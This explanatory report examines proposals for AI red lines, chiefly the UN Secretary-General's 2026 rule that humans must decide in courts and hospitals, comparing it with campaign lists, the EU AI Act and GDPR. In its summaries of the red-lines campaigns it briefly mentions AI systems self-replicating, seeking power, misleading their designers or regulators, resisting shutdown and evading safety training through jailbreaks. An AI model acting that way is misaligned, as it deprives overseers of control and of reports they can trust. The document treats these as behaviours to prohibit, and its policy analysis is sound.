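# AI red lines and the rule that humans make the final decision in justice and healthcare

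## Where the proposal comes from

An AI red line is a limit that AI systems, or the people who use them, must never cross. Campaigners want states to agree on a list of such limits, and most of their proposals concern weapons, surveillance, manipulation and systems that escape human control. In July 2026 the head of the United Nations also applied the term to a rule for courts, hospitals and police work. Under this rule, a machine may supply information about a case, but a human must make the decision and answer for it.

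António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, stated this rule in Geneva on 6 July 2026, when he opened the two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN published his remarks as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. Reuters called the meeting the first global dialogue on AI at government level in *UN chief warns AI is developing faster than rules can keep up* (2026). The meeting's mandate comes from two UN texts of 2024, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact. Delegates meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Daniel Johnson of UN News in *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

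Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity (computing power, skills and money for developing countries) and transparency about the energy and water data centres use. He said the least about red lines. He told delegates that AI must never "strip away dignity or entrench discrimination" and that in every high-stakes decision, whether in justice, healthcare or policing, "machines can inform, but humans must decide — and answer". This report covers only justice and healthcare.

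He stated the rule on courts and hospitals as a principle, which others still have to turn into law. He did not define "high-stakes" or propose a treaty, a resolution or an inspector for the rule. He was more specific elsewhere in the speech, where he set out a pledge on children with three rules for companies and demanded a ban under international law on weapons that select and kill people without human control.

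The rule does not forbid the use of AI. One of Guterres's examples of AI doing good was a mother in a rural clinic whose scan is read in minutes and whose cancer is caught in time. He objects to decisions for which nobody is responsible. When a child comes to harm, he argued in the same speech, "the algorithm did it" must never be the answer. Similarly, at a summit in India earlier in 2026, he wanted responsibility "never outsourced to an algorithm" and people able to understand decisions, challenge them and get answers, according to Open Magazine's *Guterres Urges Science-Led Global Cooperation, Calls for Facts Over Hype*.

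Guterres took the heading in his speech from a recent campaign about the dangers of advanced AI, but the rule itself is much closer to European data protection law of the 1970s.

### The campaign for international red lines

On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN's high-level meeting for its 80th anniversary. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

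At the launch, the organisers counted more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a commentary on the OECD's AI website, gives "50+" organisations for the same date. By the end of July 2026, the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines listed over 300 individuals and over 90 organisations. A few signatories work for the companies that the red lines would bind, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

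They demand an international agreement on red lines, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers' own roadmap is more modest, with only formal talks beginning that year. By the end of the year, the organisers hope for either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by ministers of willing states that launches negotiations on a treaty.

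In the roadmap, the organisers also suggested that the Geneva Dialogue lead a worldwide consultation and close in July 2026 with a document setting out clear and verifiable red lines. Guterres used their phrase at that meeting, but he did not mention the campaign, and the rule he applied it to was not one of theirs.

Two events in 2024 had led up to this. On 10 and 11 March that year, AI scientists and governance experts from China and the West met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists the hosts as the Beijing Academy of AI and the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting statement. They included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's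 highest prize (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao), and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. On the second day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials.

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the signatories drew five lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
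- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it would cross one of the other lines.

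All five red lines limit what a system does or can do. The signatories would require developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross them.

Two months later, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company would publish a framework stating when a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "deemed intolerable". If a company could not keep the risk below that threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. In the same release, Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, described these thresholds as "red lines". That description is generous, because the companies signed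 voluntarily and set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that other regulation would have to accompany them.

Judges and doctors appear neither in this history nor in the Global Call's published examples. For human uses of AI, the organisers list nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and social scoring, AI that passes itself off as human, child safety, and persuasion of whole populations at a level beyond human experts. For the behaviour of AI systems, they list cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that nobody can switch off once control is lost. They stress that the campaign endorses no particular red line, but they report that the same six subjects, which did not include courts or hospitals, came up independently in each of their workshops.

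The omission follows from the organisers' argument. They defend red lines as the lowest common denominator among states, the few prohibitions that even rivals can accept because the disasters they address would cross borders. A wrong bail decision in Lyon does no harm in Beijing, so the case for a human judge does not rest on a shared interest in avoiding global catastrophe.

Still, two of the examples resemble Guterres's rule because they would require a person to stand between a machine's output and its effect. One would forbid states from delegating nuclear launch authority to an AI system, and the organisers point out that the American and Chinese heads of state agreed on this principle in 2024. The other would forbid weapons that kill without "meaningful human control and clear human accountability", which is close to "decide and answer" applied to weapons.

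### The rule against judging people by machine

In January 1978, France put into law the idea that a computer should not judge a person. Christian Djeffal (2020) traced the rule's history in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* and found that earlier data protection laws, such as that of the German state of Hesse, did not include it. Lanna (2026), in *France*, traces the first French standards for public algorithms to the 1978 act as well.

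The French government's 1976 bill followed a scandal, when the press revealed that the government planned to combine the data it held on each citizen under a single identifier in a database called SAFARI. The bill would have prohibited completely automated decisions in courts and public administration, and parliament extended the prohibition to private bodies. Machines that could make such decisions hardly existed at the time. Djeffal quotes the parliamentary report on the bill. Its drafters had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and disapproved of them. They conceded that human decisions are fallible too, but they worried that decisions would lose their "humane character" and that officials would take to a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", above all where someone has to interpret the law.

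The English translation of *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978 on Data Processing, Data Files* (1978) prohibits any governmental or private decision that involves an appraisal of human conduct from being "based solely on" automatic processing of data describing a person's profile or personality. Its rule for judicial decisions omits the word "solely". A ministry or a bank could therefore use a computed profile if it also relied on something else, but a court could not base its judgment on one even in part. Djeffal concludes that for the judiciary the legislators outlawed decision support as well as automated decisions.

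Guterres's rule is weaker than the French rule of 1978. He lets machines inform judges, but the French rule did not let them use a machine-generated profile of the defendant.

The French wording also covers only decisions that appraise human conduct. Sentencing and granting parole do that, but finding a tumour on a scan does not. The healthcare half of Guterres's rule therefore has no real precedent in the 1978 prohibition.

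The idea spread from France to the rest of the European Union in a weaker form. The first international treaty on data protection, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1981, had no provision on automated decisions. When the European Commission drafted a data protection directive in 1990, it proposed a general, unqualified prohibition modelled on the French one. The European Parliament then added exceptions and a right for people to learn and challenge the information and arguments that had counted against them. The final text, Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, gave people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, with exceptions. Lee Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, calls it a "qualified right". Every member state had to write a version of Article 15 into national law. Its successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's current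 data protection law.

The Commission's explanation of its draft, which Djeffal also quotes, is still relevant. The Commission expected that software would come to have an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that human decision-makers might give its results too much weight and so give up their own responsibility. If that was right, a human signature at the end of the process guarantees little. Yet the legal right covered only decisions based on automated processing alone, so a decision might well fall outside it if an official signed it without paying attention.

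The principle reached medicine at the global level in 2021, when UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation calls for "final human determination" where a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse, or a matter of life and death. Many hospital decisions and some judicial ones fit that description. All 193 member states adopted the Recommendation, though it does not bind them as a treaty would. The Global Call's organisers also cite it as a precedent, but for its position on social scoring and mass surveillance, and they do not mention the sentence about final human determination.

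By combining the two traditions, Guterres goes further than either. The European right has exceptions, which a red line by definition does not. The campaign's red lines have no exceptions, but they concern a handful of extreme cases, whereas courts and hospitals make very large numbers of high-stakes decisions every day. An absolute rule that applies this often will be hard to write.

### Three kinds of system

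It will also have to cover machines that work in quite different ways. At least three kinds are at issue in courts and hospitals.

A **statistical risk score** is a number that estimates how likely an event is for a particular person. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, work out which features tended to go with the outcome, and give each feature a weight. The software then combines the weights for each new case. In a court, the event may be a new offence by a defendant whom the judge is thinking of releasing. Djeffal notes that predictions of this sort in American courts set off much of the recent debate about governing algorithms. In a hospital, a score built from pulse, temperature and blood tests can warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A well-calibrated risk of 30 per cent means that about thirty in a hundred people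 with the same score go on to reoffend, but it doesn't show whether a particular defendant would be one of them.

A **language model** produces text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. A judge can give it the filings in a case and ask for a draft ruling. A doctor can give it the notes and test results and ask which diagnoses to consider. Unlike a score, the answer comes with reasons in fluent prose, whether or not it is correct. Someone who signs such a draft has accepted an argument and may never have formed their own, so it is already a slight stretch to say that the model "informs" the decision.

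An **agent** is an AI system that takes actions, usually a language model with access to other software. The model chooses a step, the software executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Guterres had systems like these in mind when he spoke of AI "acting online and making choices with less and less human oversight". An agent in a court registry could read incoming claims, check them against the time limits and reject the late ones. An agent in a hospital could work through requests for repeat prescriptions and send those it approves straight to the pharmacy. A score or a draft affects the defendant or the patient only when somebody acts on it, whereas an agent can act without anyone stepping in. If a human is to decide the claim, the court has to choose beforehand which steps need a person's approval and build the software to stop at them.

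## What counts as a red line

The Global Call for AI Red Lines defines a red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". A court that lists the steps its software may never take alone has drawn something close to a red line, though the Global Call's definition is stricter. The Global Call also describes red lines as limits that states agree on together, but that agreement is a goal rather than a requirement, since one country can forbid a practice just as absolutely on its own. A red line differs from other rules because it is specific and always holds.

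A principle isn't specific enough to be a red line. Guterres's demand that AI must never entrench discrimination is worded as a prohibition, but people who accept it can disagree about what it prohibits. For example, a bail score might be equally accurate for two ethnic groups and still wrongly label more members of one group as dangerous. The principle doesn't settle whether that score is prohibited.

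A conditional threshold can be specific, but a company may go past it in some cases. The Seoul commitments include the words "unless adequately mitigated", so a company that reaches its threshold may continue once it considers its safeguards good enough. Similarly, OpenAI's safety framework commits the company to halting development if a model reaches a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, but only until it has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard.

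A duty attached to a high-risk use is even further from being a red line. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI from 2024, software that helps a judge research the facts and the law counts as high-risk. The developer must test and document it, and design it so that people can oversee it, before selling it. A developer who skips these steps breaks the law, but courts remain free to use such software.

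The campaign's organisers don't always distinguish outright bans from conditional commitments and duties. They cite the Seoul commitments and the companies' frameworks as existing red lines, although both are conditional. Under the heading of children's safety, they combine a ban on AI-generated abuse images with a duty to assess the effect on children's rights before release. Their list therefore contains fewer real precedents than it appears to.

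### Limits on use and limits on behaviour

A red line can limit either how people and organisations use an AI system or how the system itself behaves, including what it is able to do. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* illustrates the difference with surveillance. A red line on use prohibits anyone from deploying a system to track people in public, even if the system is technically capable of it. A red line on behaviour requires developers to build the system so that it cannot do this at all, even when a user worried about burglars asks an agent to watch the neighbours. The system must also withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

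Some red lines limit how people use AI, such as bans on social scoring and on running critical infrastructure without human oversight. Others limit how a model behaves, such as requirements that it refuse every request for help with biological weapons and never claim to be a person. Someone who breaks a limit on use can be punished afterwards. For limits on behaviour, the campaign wants developers to prove compliance before release, because fines are no help after an irreversible loss of control.

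The rule for hospitals could take either form. As a limit on use, it would forbid a hospital to let a machine's decision take effect on a patient without a clinician's approval. As a limit on behaviour, it would require an AI agent to be incapable of issuing an order alone. The same article concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot prove that a model will stay within the second kind of limit. A hospital can avoid this problem by restricting the agent's access. If the pharmacy's software accepts only orders signed with a clinician's credentials, nobody has to prove anything about the model's inner workings.

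### Three tests and four cases

The organisers want red lines to be clear and verifiable, and they define them as holding under any circumstances. This gives three tests for a proposed red line: whether people can tell if somebody has crossed it, whether an outsider can check, and whether it holds without exceptions.

**AI authority over nuclear launch.** The core of this rule is clear because a human with the authority to launch either gave the order or did not. The organisers' version is vaguer because it also covers "critical command-and-control decisions". For example, if software reports that missiles will land in ten minutes, the president still makes the decision but may have little real choice. Outsiders can check almost nothing about compliance because states keep their command systems secret. But the rule needs no exceptions, since its supporters can't think of a case in which they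 would want a machine to launch.

**Generation of child abuse images.** A court can usually say whether an image is illegal, so this line is clear as a limit on use. Outsiders can also test whether a publicly available model will generate such images, but if it does, the test has produced illegal material. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which adds this prohibition to the AI Act, therefore exempts legitimate safety testing. It also exempts police who lawfully generate such material to investigate crime.

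Users break the European ban only if they use an AI system for the purpose of generating abuse images, so someone who generates one by accident does not break it. Companies may not supply a system intended for that purpose, or a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and "reasonable and adequate" safeguards are missing. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. So even for the practice that people agree on most readily, legislators wrote an absolute rule for users with a criminal purpose and a partly conditional one, close to the Seoul formula, for companies.

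**Self-replication without authorisation.** Copying is an identifiable act, and the campaign considers this line easier to define than most. But the organisers' wording also covers systems that can significantly improve themselves, which is much harder to define because ordinary software already makes other software faster. Outsiders would have trouble checking compliance, since the copying could happen entirely inside a company's data centre. The rule has no written exceptions, but its effect depends on what counts as authorisation. For example, it is unclear whether an engineer who approves in advance every copy a system makes in a month has authorised each one.

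The rule **"Humans must decide in healthcare"** fails all three tests as it stands. It doesn't specify which decisions it covers, and a hospital makes thousands every day, from amputating a leg to moving an appointment. It also doesn't define what deciding involves, so observers will disagree about whether a doctor who accepts a recommendation with one click has made a human decision. An inspector would find the doctor's name in the record but couldn't tell from it whether she had thought about the case for an hour or a second.

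The rule also needs exceptions. An implanted defibrillator detects a lethal heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, and waiting for a cardiologist to approve the shock could kill the patient. The software in today's devices may be too simple to count as AI, but more advanced software that did count would need the same exception.

### Turning "humans must decide" into a prohibition

The instruction "humans must decide" becomes a prohibition only when it identifies an event that must not happen. Here, the event is that a decision takes effect for a patient or defendant without the required human judgment. The rule then becomes "no decision of a specified kind takes effect unless a specified condition is met."

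One example of a red line is that no decision to withdraw life support takes effect unless a doctor who has examined the patient has made it. An inspector can find violations by looking for cases in which life support was withdrawn without such a doctor's decision. The rule applies in the same way whether the AI produces a score, drafts text or acts as an agent, because it concerns the moment when the decision takes effect and doesn't limit how much help the doctor had.

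This form also allows a rule without exceptions in a field as varied as medicine. If D excludes the defibrillator's shock from the start, the shock is not an exception to the rule. The campaign's lines on nuclear launch and self-replication have the same structure.

I think the Seoul promise has this structure too, since "unless adequately mitigated" is a condition, but its condition differs from the medical one. Somebody else can look into whether a doctor examined the patient, because that is a fact about the past. Adequate mitigation is a matter of degree, and in Seoul the companies largely kept that judgment to themselves. If C for hospitals were "appropriate human involvement", and each hospital decided what was appropriate, the medical rule would be no more of a red line than the Seoul commitments are.

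The rule's usefulness therefore depends on D and C, and the three tests don't guarantee good choices of either. Suppose C is that an employee has pressed a button marked "approve". Anyone can tell whether that happened, the computer's log proves it, and the rule can apply without exception. The rule would therefore count as a red line, but it would protect nobody.

The choices of C and D together also determine how much staff time is needed. Suppose C requires ten minutes of a doctor's attention. If D covers 60,000 decisions a year, the hospital needs 10,000 hours of doctors' time, or about six doctors who do nothing else. If D covers 600 decisions, it needs 100 hours. A legislature that wants a demanding C will probably have to accept a narrow D. If it insists on a very broad D, doctors will tend to just press the button.

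Even with enough staff, D is hard to word. A precise rule might say that no AI system may change a patient's dose of medicine unless a doctor has approved the change. This would forbid an automatic insulin pump from adjusting the dose every few minutes, even though the patient and her doctor chose it for that purpose. But it would allow software that sorts referral letters to put a man with an early tumour at the end of a six-month queue, because that changes no dose, although the delay may kill him.

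A looser standard, that AI must not make important treatment decisions without appropriate human involvement, could avoid both mistakes. It would allow the pump, because the doctor set its limits, and a sensible reader would also apply it to the queue. But the hospital has an incentive to save money, and it can argue that ordering a queue is administration rather than treatment, or that a monthly audit of the software is appropriate involvement. Anyone can predict the sharp rule's mistakes from its text, but the looser standard's results depend on whoever applies it first.

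Rule-makers usually define D by its effect on the person, then list cases that clearly fall inside it and cases that clearly fall outside it. The European Union took roughly this approach with its list of prohibitions.

### A list of prohibitions already in force

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the closest thing to a list of AI red lines in binding law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* uses that term for it. The article has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. A company that violates it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

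The list was shorter and stricter at first. In slides on the original proposal of 2021, the Council of the EU showed three "absolute" prohibitions without exceptions (subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, and social scoring by public authorities) and set them apart from a fourth, on live biometric identification by police. The final Act has eight, and nearly all of them contain a limit of some kind:

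| Article 5 prohibits | It does not prohibit |
| --- | --- |
| Manipulating people by hidden or deceptive techniques | Manipulation unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Exploitation unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Social scoring | Scores that lead to no unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate disadvantage |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime |
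| Building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images | No exception stated |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Systems for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, beliefs or sexual orientation | Labelling of lawfully acquired data, and some police work |
| Live biometric identification in public places by police | Three kinds of search, with authorisation |

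Only the ban on scraping has no exceptions and applies whether or not anyone is harmed. None of the Act applies to military or national security uses, so it would not stop a member state from giving an AI system authority over nuclear weapons.

The police exception is the most detailed. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, officers may use live face recognition in public places for three purposes. They may look for particular victims and missing people, prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority. *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide, explains that in urgent cases they may start at once and request approval within 24 hours. This is a D-and-C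 rule because live identification needs both a permitted purpose and the agreement of a judge or an equivalent authority. Anyone who takes "under any circumstances" literally will not call it a red line. Yet it is much easier to check than most of the campaign's examples, because somebody outside the police has to sign a decision about a particular search.

The ban on predicting crime comes closest to Guterres's concern about justice. It forbids using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling here means automatically evaluating someone from personal data, such as where they live, who they know and how much debt they have.

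In Article 5, "solely" refers to what the prediction is based on, whereas in the French act of 1978 and the European data protection rules that followed it, the word refers to whether a machine decided alone. On the article's wording, a police officer or a judge who reads a purely profile-based score and then decides personally is still using a forbidden system. For this one practice, European law is stricter than Guterres, because it does not allow the machine even to inform a human's decision.

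A small change in the inputs may be enough to escape the ban. A developer who adds a fact about an actual offence to the profile can argue that the score no longer rests *solely* on profiling. Scores for people already on trial will often contain such facts, so the ban probably affects bail and sentencing less than it affects predictions about people whom nobody has accused of anything. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* stresses that Article 5 requires an assessment of each case. The European Commission published long guidelines in February 2025 to help with this, but they do not bind the courts.

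Two more prohibitions will apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*: one on intimate images of people who have not consented, and one on child abuse material. The list can therefore grow, which is a point in favour of prohibitions by statute. The European Union has not added a rule that humans must decide in courts or hospitals, where it mostly regulates AI through the duties for high-risk systems.

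### Objections from AI researchers

Many people who build AI systems doubt that fixed red lines are workable. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to an interview and spoke to the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so in the past, nine were academics, three came from elsewhere in industry and two came from non-profits. The interviews covered AI that automates AI research, which 20 of the 25 named as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Near the end, the interviewers asked about red lines for this kind of automation.

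The participants were divided on whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems, including the difficulty of specifying a line. A forecasting researcher argued, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it. For example, a score on a particular test is concrete, but a model could pass the test and be harmless, or fail it and be dangerous. Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance. A researcher at a leading company called verification "a nightmare", and some thought it would take an unjustifiable amount of surveillance.

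The third problem was timing. A red line may block useful work if it comes too early and is useless if it comes too late. One participant expected any threshold fixed now to look silly in hindsight. Another described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Several sceptics preferred transparency, meaning mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research and more insight into the models they use only internally. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured such measures. In the results, they count five who clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds. These claims differ because a participant can want both reports and prohibitions.

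The study is useful for the reasons participants gave, but much less useful for estimating how common each position is. The sample was not random, six in seven of those invited did not take part, and one author developed the analysis categories alone. Field and colleagues also used an AI model, Claude, to classify participants' positions. More importantly, they told participants that a red line is a limit that should trigger a big response when crossed, which describes a trigger for action rather than a prohibition. Some of the doubts may therefore have less force against a ban, although an optional question did ask about a treaty against systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously.

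The campaign has an answer to each problem, some better than others. On specification, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The article tries this on "power-seeking", which it suggests defining as an action that gives the system a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. That definition seems to include installing a useful program at a user's request. The article acknowledges that the concept is difficult and offers a better alternative, a list of special cases.

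The campaign puts the burden of proof on developers. The operator of a nuclear plant must show that a serious accident is extremely unlikely before the plant may run, and nobody lowers the standard because the operator finds it hard to meet. The campaign argues that AI developers who cannot show that their systems stay within the red lines should likewise redesign them. The organisers also argue that waiting is the greater risk. They cite expert forecasts, reported in a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation, with a median date of 2027 for AI that can replicate and spread on the internet by itself.

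*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, describes a problem with comparing AI to nuclear power. Nuclear engineers can calculate the chance of an accident because they know most of the ways a reactor can fail. They break an accident down into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. A general-purpose AI system works in open-ended surroundings and can fail in ways nobody has listed. Regulators can still demand proof of safety, but they and developers have no agreed method for producing it.

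The paper mainly criticizes existing red lines for lacking quantities. For instance, company frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift" for someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues agree that this identifies a real danger, but two regulators could apply the phrase to the same model and reach opposite results. The campaign's own example, AI that finds and exploits software flaws so fast that it "systematically outpaces" the people repairing them, has the same problem. California's SB 53 does better by setting the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify how probable that harm must be before a developer has to act.

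Estimating the probability is hard. In one method the paper compares, analysts estimate how often attackers make an attempt, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. Multiplying the three gives the expected damage per year. If each estimate is three times too high, the result is 27 times too high. Analysts can model only some of the possible attacks, so their totals tend to be lower bounds, but setting a safety limit requires knowing the worst plausible case. The catastrophes in question have not happened, so analysts also have no record to test the model against.

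This complaint mostly doesn't apply to a rule for hospitals and courts in the D-and-C form, because nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster. An inspector counts the decisions of kind D that took effect without condition C, and the permitted number is zero. Compliance should also be easier to verify than in an AI company's data centre, because courts and hospitals already keep a record of each case.

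The specification problem applies fully to courts and hospitals. People want the rule to ensure that somebody has really judged the case, but an inspector can check only a signature, how many minutes a file was open, or a paragraph of written reasons. A doctor or a judge can produce each of these without having judged anything.

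## What it means for a human to decide

To tell whether the person who signed a decision also made it, an observer has to know when that person saw the machine's result and what would have happened if they had done nothing.

### Six ways to divide a decision

Suppose a judge must rule on whether a defendant stays in jail until his trial, and the court has software that estimates his risk of reoffending. The court can divide the work in six ways:

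1. No AI: the judge hears both sides, reads the file and rules.
2. Human first: the judge writes down a provisional ruling, then opens the risk score and may change her mind.
3. AI first: the judge reads the score, then the file, and rules.
4. Veto: the software's result takes effect at five o'clock unless the judge stops it.
5. Appeal: the software's result takes effect at once, and a judge looks at the case only if the defendant appeals.
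6. AI alone: the software's result takes effect, and no human hears appeals.

Guterres said that machines "can inform", so his rule permits the human-first arrangement but doesn't require a court to use AI. It clearly forbids AI from deciding alone. People who accept the rule could still disagree about whether it permits the AI-first, veto and appeal arrangements.

Most people use "decision support" to mean the AI-first arrangement, in which the judge sees the score before forming a view. She still makes the ruling, but her view is never independent of the score. If she has read "high risk" on page one, she may see a missed appointment on page nine as a warning sign rather than a mix-up over dates. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence, measure the strength of this effect. The human-first arrangement, in which she records her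 own view before seeing the score, avoids the problem and leaves a record of how often the score changed her mind. However, it saves her no time, and courts and hospitals often buy the software to save time.

The judge's silence is not evidence that she chose to let the result stand, though supporters of the veto can argue that she had the power to stop it and chose not to. If she was ill that afternoon, the result took effect just as it would have if she had studied it for an hour. A veto is compatible with Guterres's rule only if doing nothing can count as deciding.

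The appeal arrangement is harder to defend. A human makes the final decision only for defendants who appeal, and they wait in a cell in the meantime. Guterres's rule covers "every high-stakes decision", and here a machine makes the first decision in every case.

People can also disagree about which step is the decision. Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *When can we Kick (Some) Humans "Out of the Loop"?*, discuss software from Singapore that reads scans for lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the lower spine. They split the patient's care into seven steps: the first visit, the scan, marking out the anatomy, grading the narrowing, the diagnosis, the prognosis and the choice of treatment. They would let software do the radiologist's work, up to the diagnosis, without a radiologist checking it. A surgeon would still see the patient and decide whether to operate.

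When an AI writes a radiology report without a radiologist and a surgeon reads it before deciding, the process is AI alone within the radiology department but AI first for the patient. Muyskens and colleagues accept that both descriptions are fair, and that they are removing only some humans from one "loop".

One argument that software for reading spine images poses little risk is that the surgeon would catch a false alarm before operating. This safeguard is weaker when the software misses a problem. If it reports a healthy spine, a busy surgeon may send the patient home without opening the images. The software's reading, which only informs the surgeon's decision when the surgeon checks the images, is then in effect the final decision.

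The time savings are also a weak reason to remove the radiologist. Muyskens and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the software cut the time for a report from about ten minutes to three, with a radiologist still checking every result. Removing the radiologist would save at most three more minutes. That saving matters most where there is no radiologist, and Muyskens and colleagues point out that some scans in poor countries go unread.

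### What makes a review meaningful

In the AI-first and veto arrangements, whether a human really decides depends on the quality of the human's review. A review is meaningful if the reviewer could really have reached a different result. To do that, the reviewer needs authority, competence, information, time and the freedom to disagree with the AI.

A reviewer with authority can change the outcome herself before it takes effect. A nurse who can only report a suspected mistake to the software's supplier doesn't have this authority. In *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, Chambers describes the same requirement for employers who use AI to hire.

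A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the AI system. An expert cardiologist, for example, may not know that the software performs badly on patients with pacemakers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposes training reviewers to understand a system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

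The reviewer also needs to see the evidence behind the result. A judge who sees only a score of "7 out of 10" can disagree with it, but she would be guessing. It helps even more if she knows facts that are missing from the software's data, for example that the defendant has just found a job and a place to live.

The time needed to review a recommendation varies from case to case, so no single minimum will work. But simple arithmetic is enough to show that some workloads are impossible. A doctor who must review 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each if she takes no breaks. If a typical patient's notes take five minutes to read, she can't read them all.

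The freedom to disagree with the software is the easiest condition to overlook, since an employer can undermine it without forbidding anything. If a hospital requires a ten-minute written explanation whenever a doctor overrides the software, but none when she agrees, a tired doctor has a good reason to agree. The hospital could fix this by requiring a short explanation either way, or by not penalising doctors who take longer.

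These conditions give the reviewer an opportunity to judge the case, but they don't ensure that she does. A doctor with plenty of time can still approve a recommendation without considering it. It is also hard to tell from the outcomes whether a reviewer judged the cases herself. If the software is right 99 per cent of the time, even a perfect reviewer has about a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing to correct in a hundred cases. Constant agreement with the software is therefore a reason to audit the reviewer, but it is weak evidence of rubber-stamping until the number of cases is large.

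### "Solely" in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision, so the organisation may let AI decide first but must offer an appeal to a human.

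The rule is stricter for health data. A fully automated decision based on this data needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a contract isn't enough. A separate directive from 2016 covers criminal justice. It prohibits similar decisions unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole for decisions that a person signs without careful review. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close it in joint guidelines in 2018. They stated that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had dismissed several drivers for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their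 involvement was little more than symbolic.

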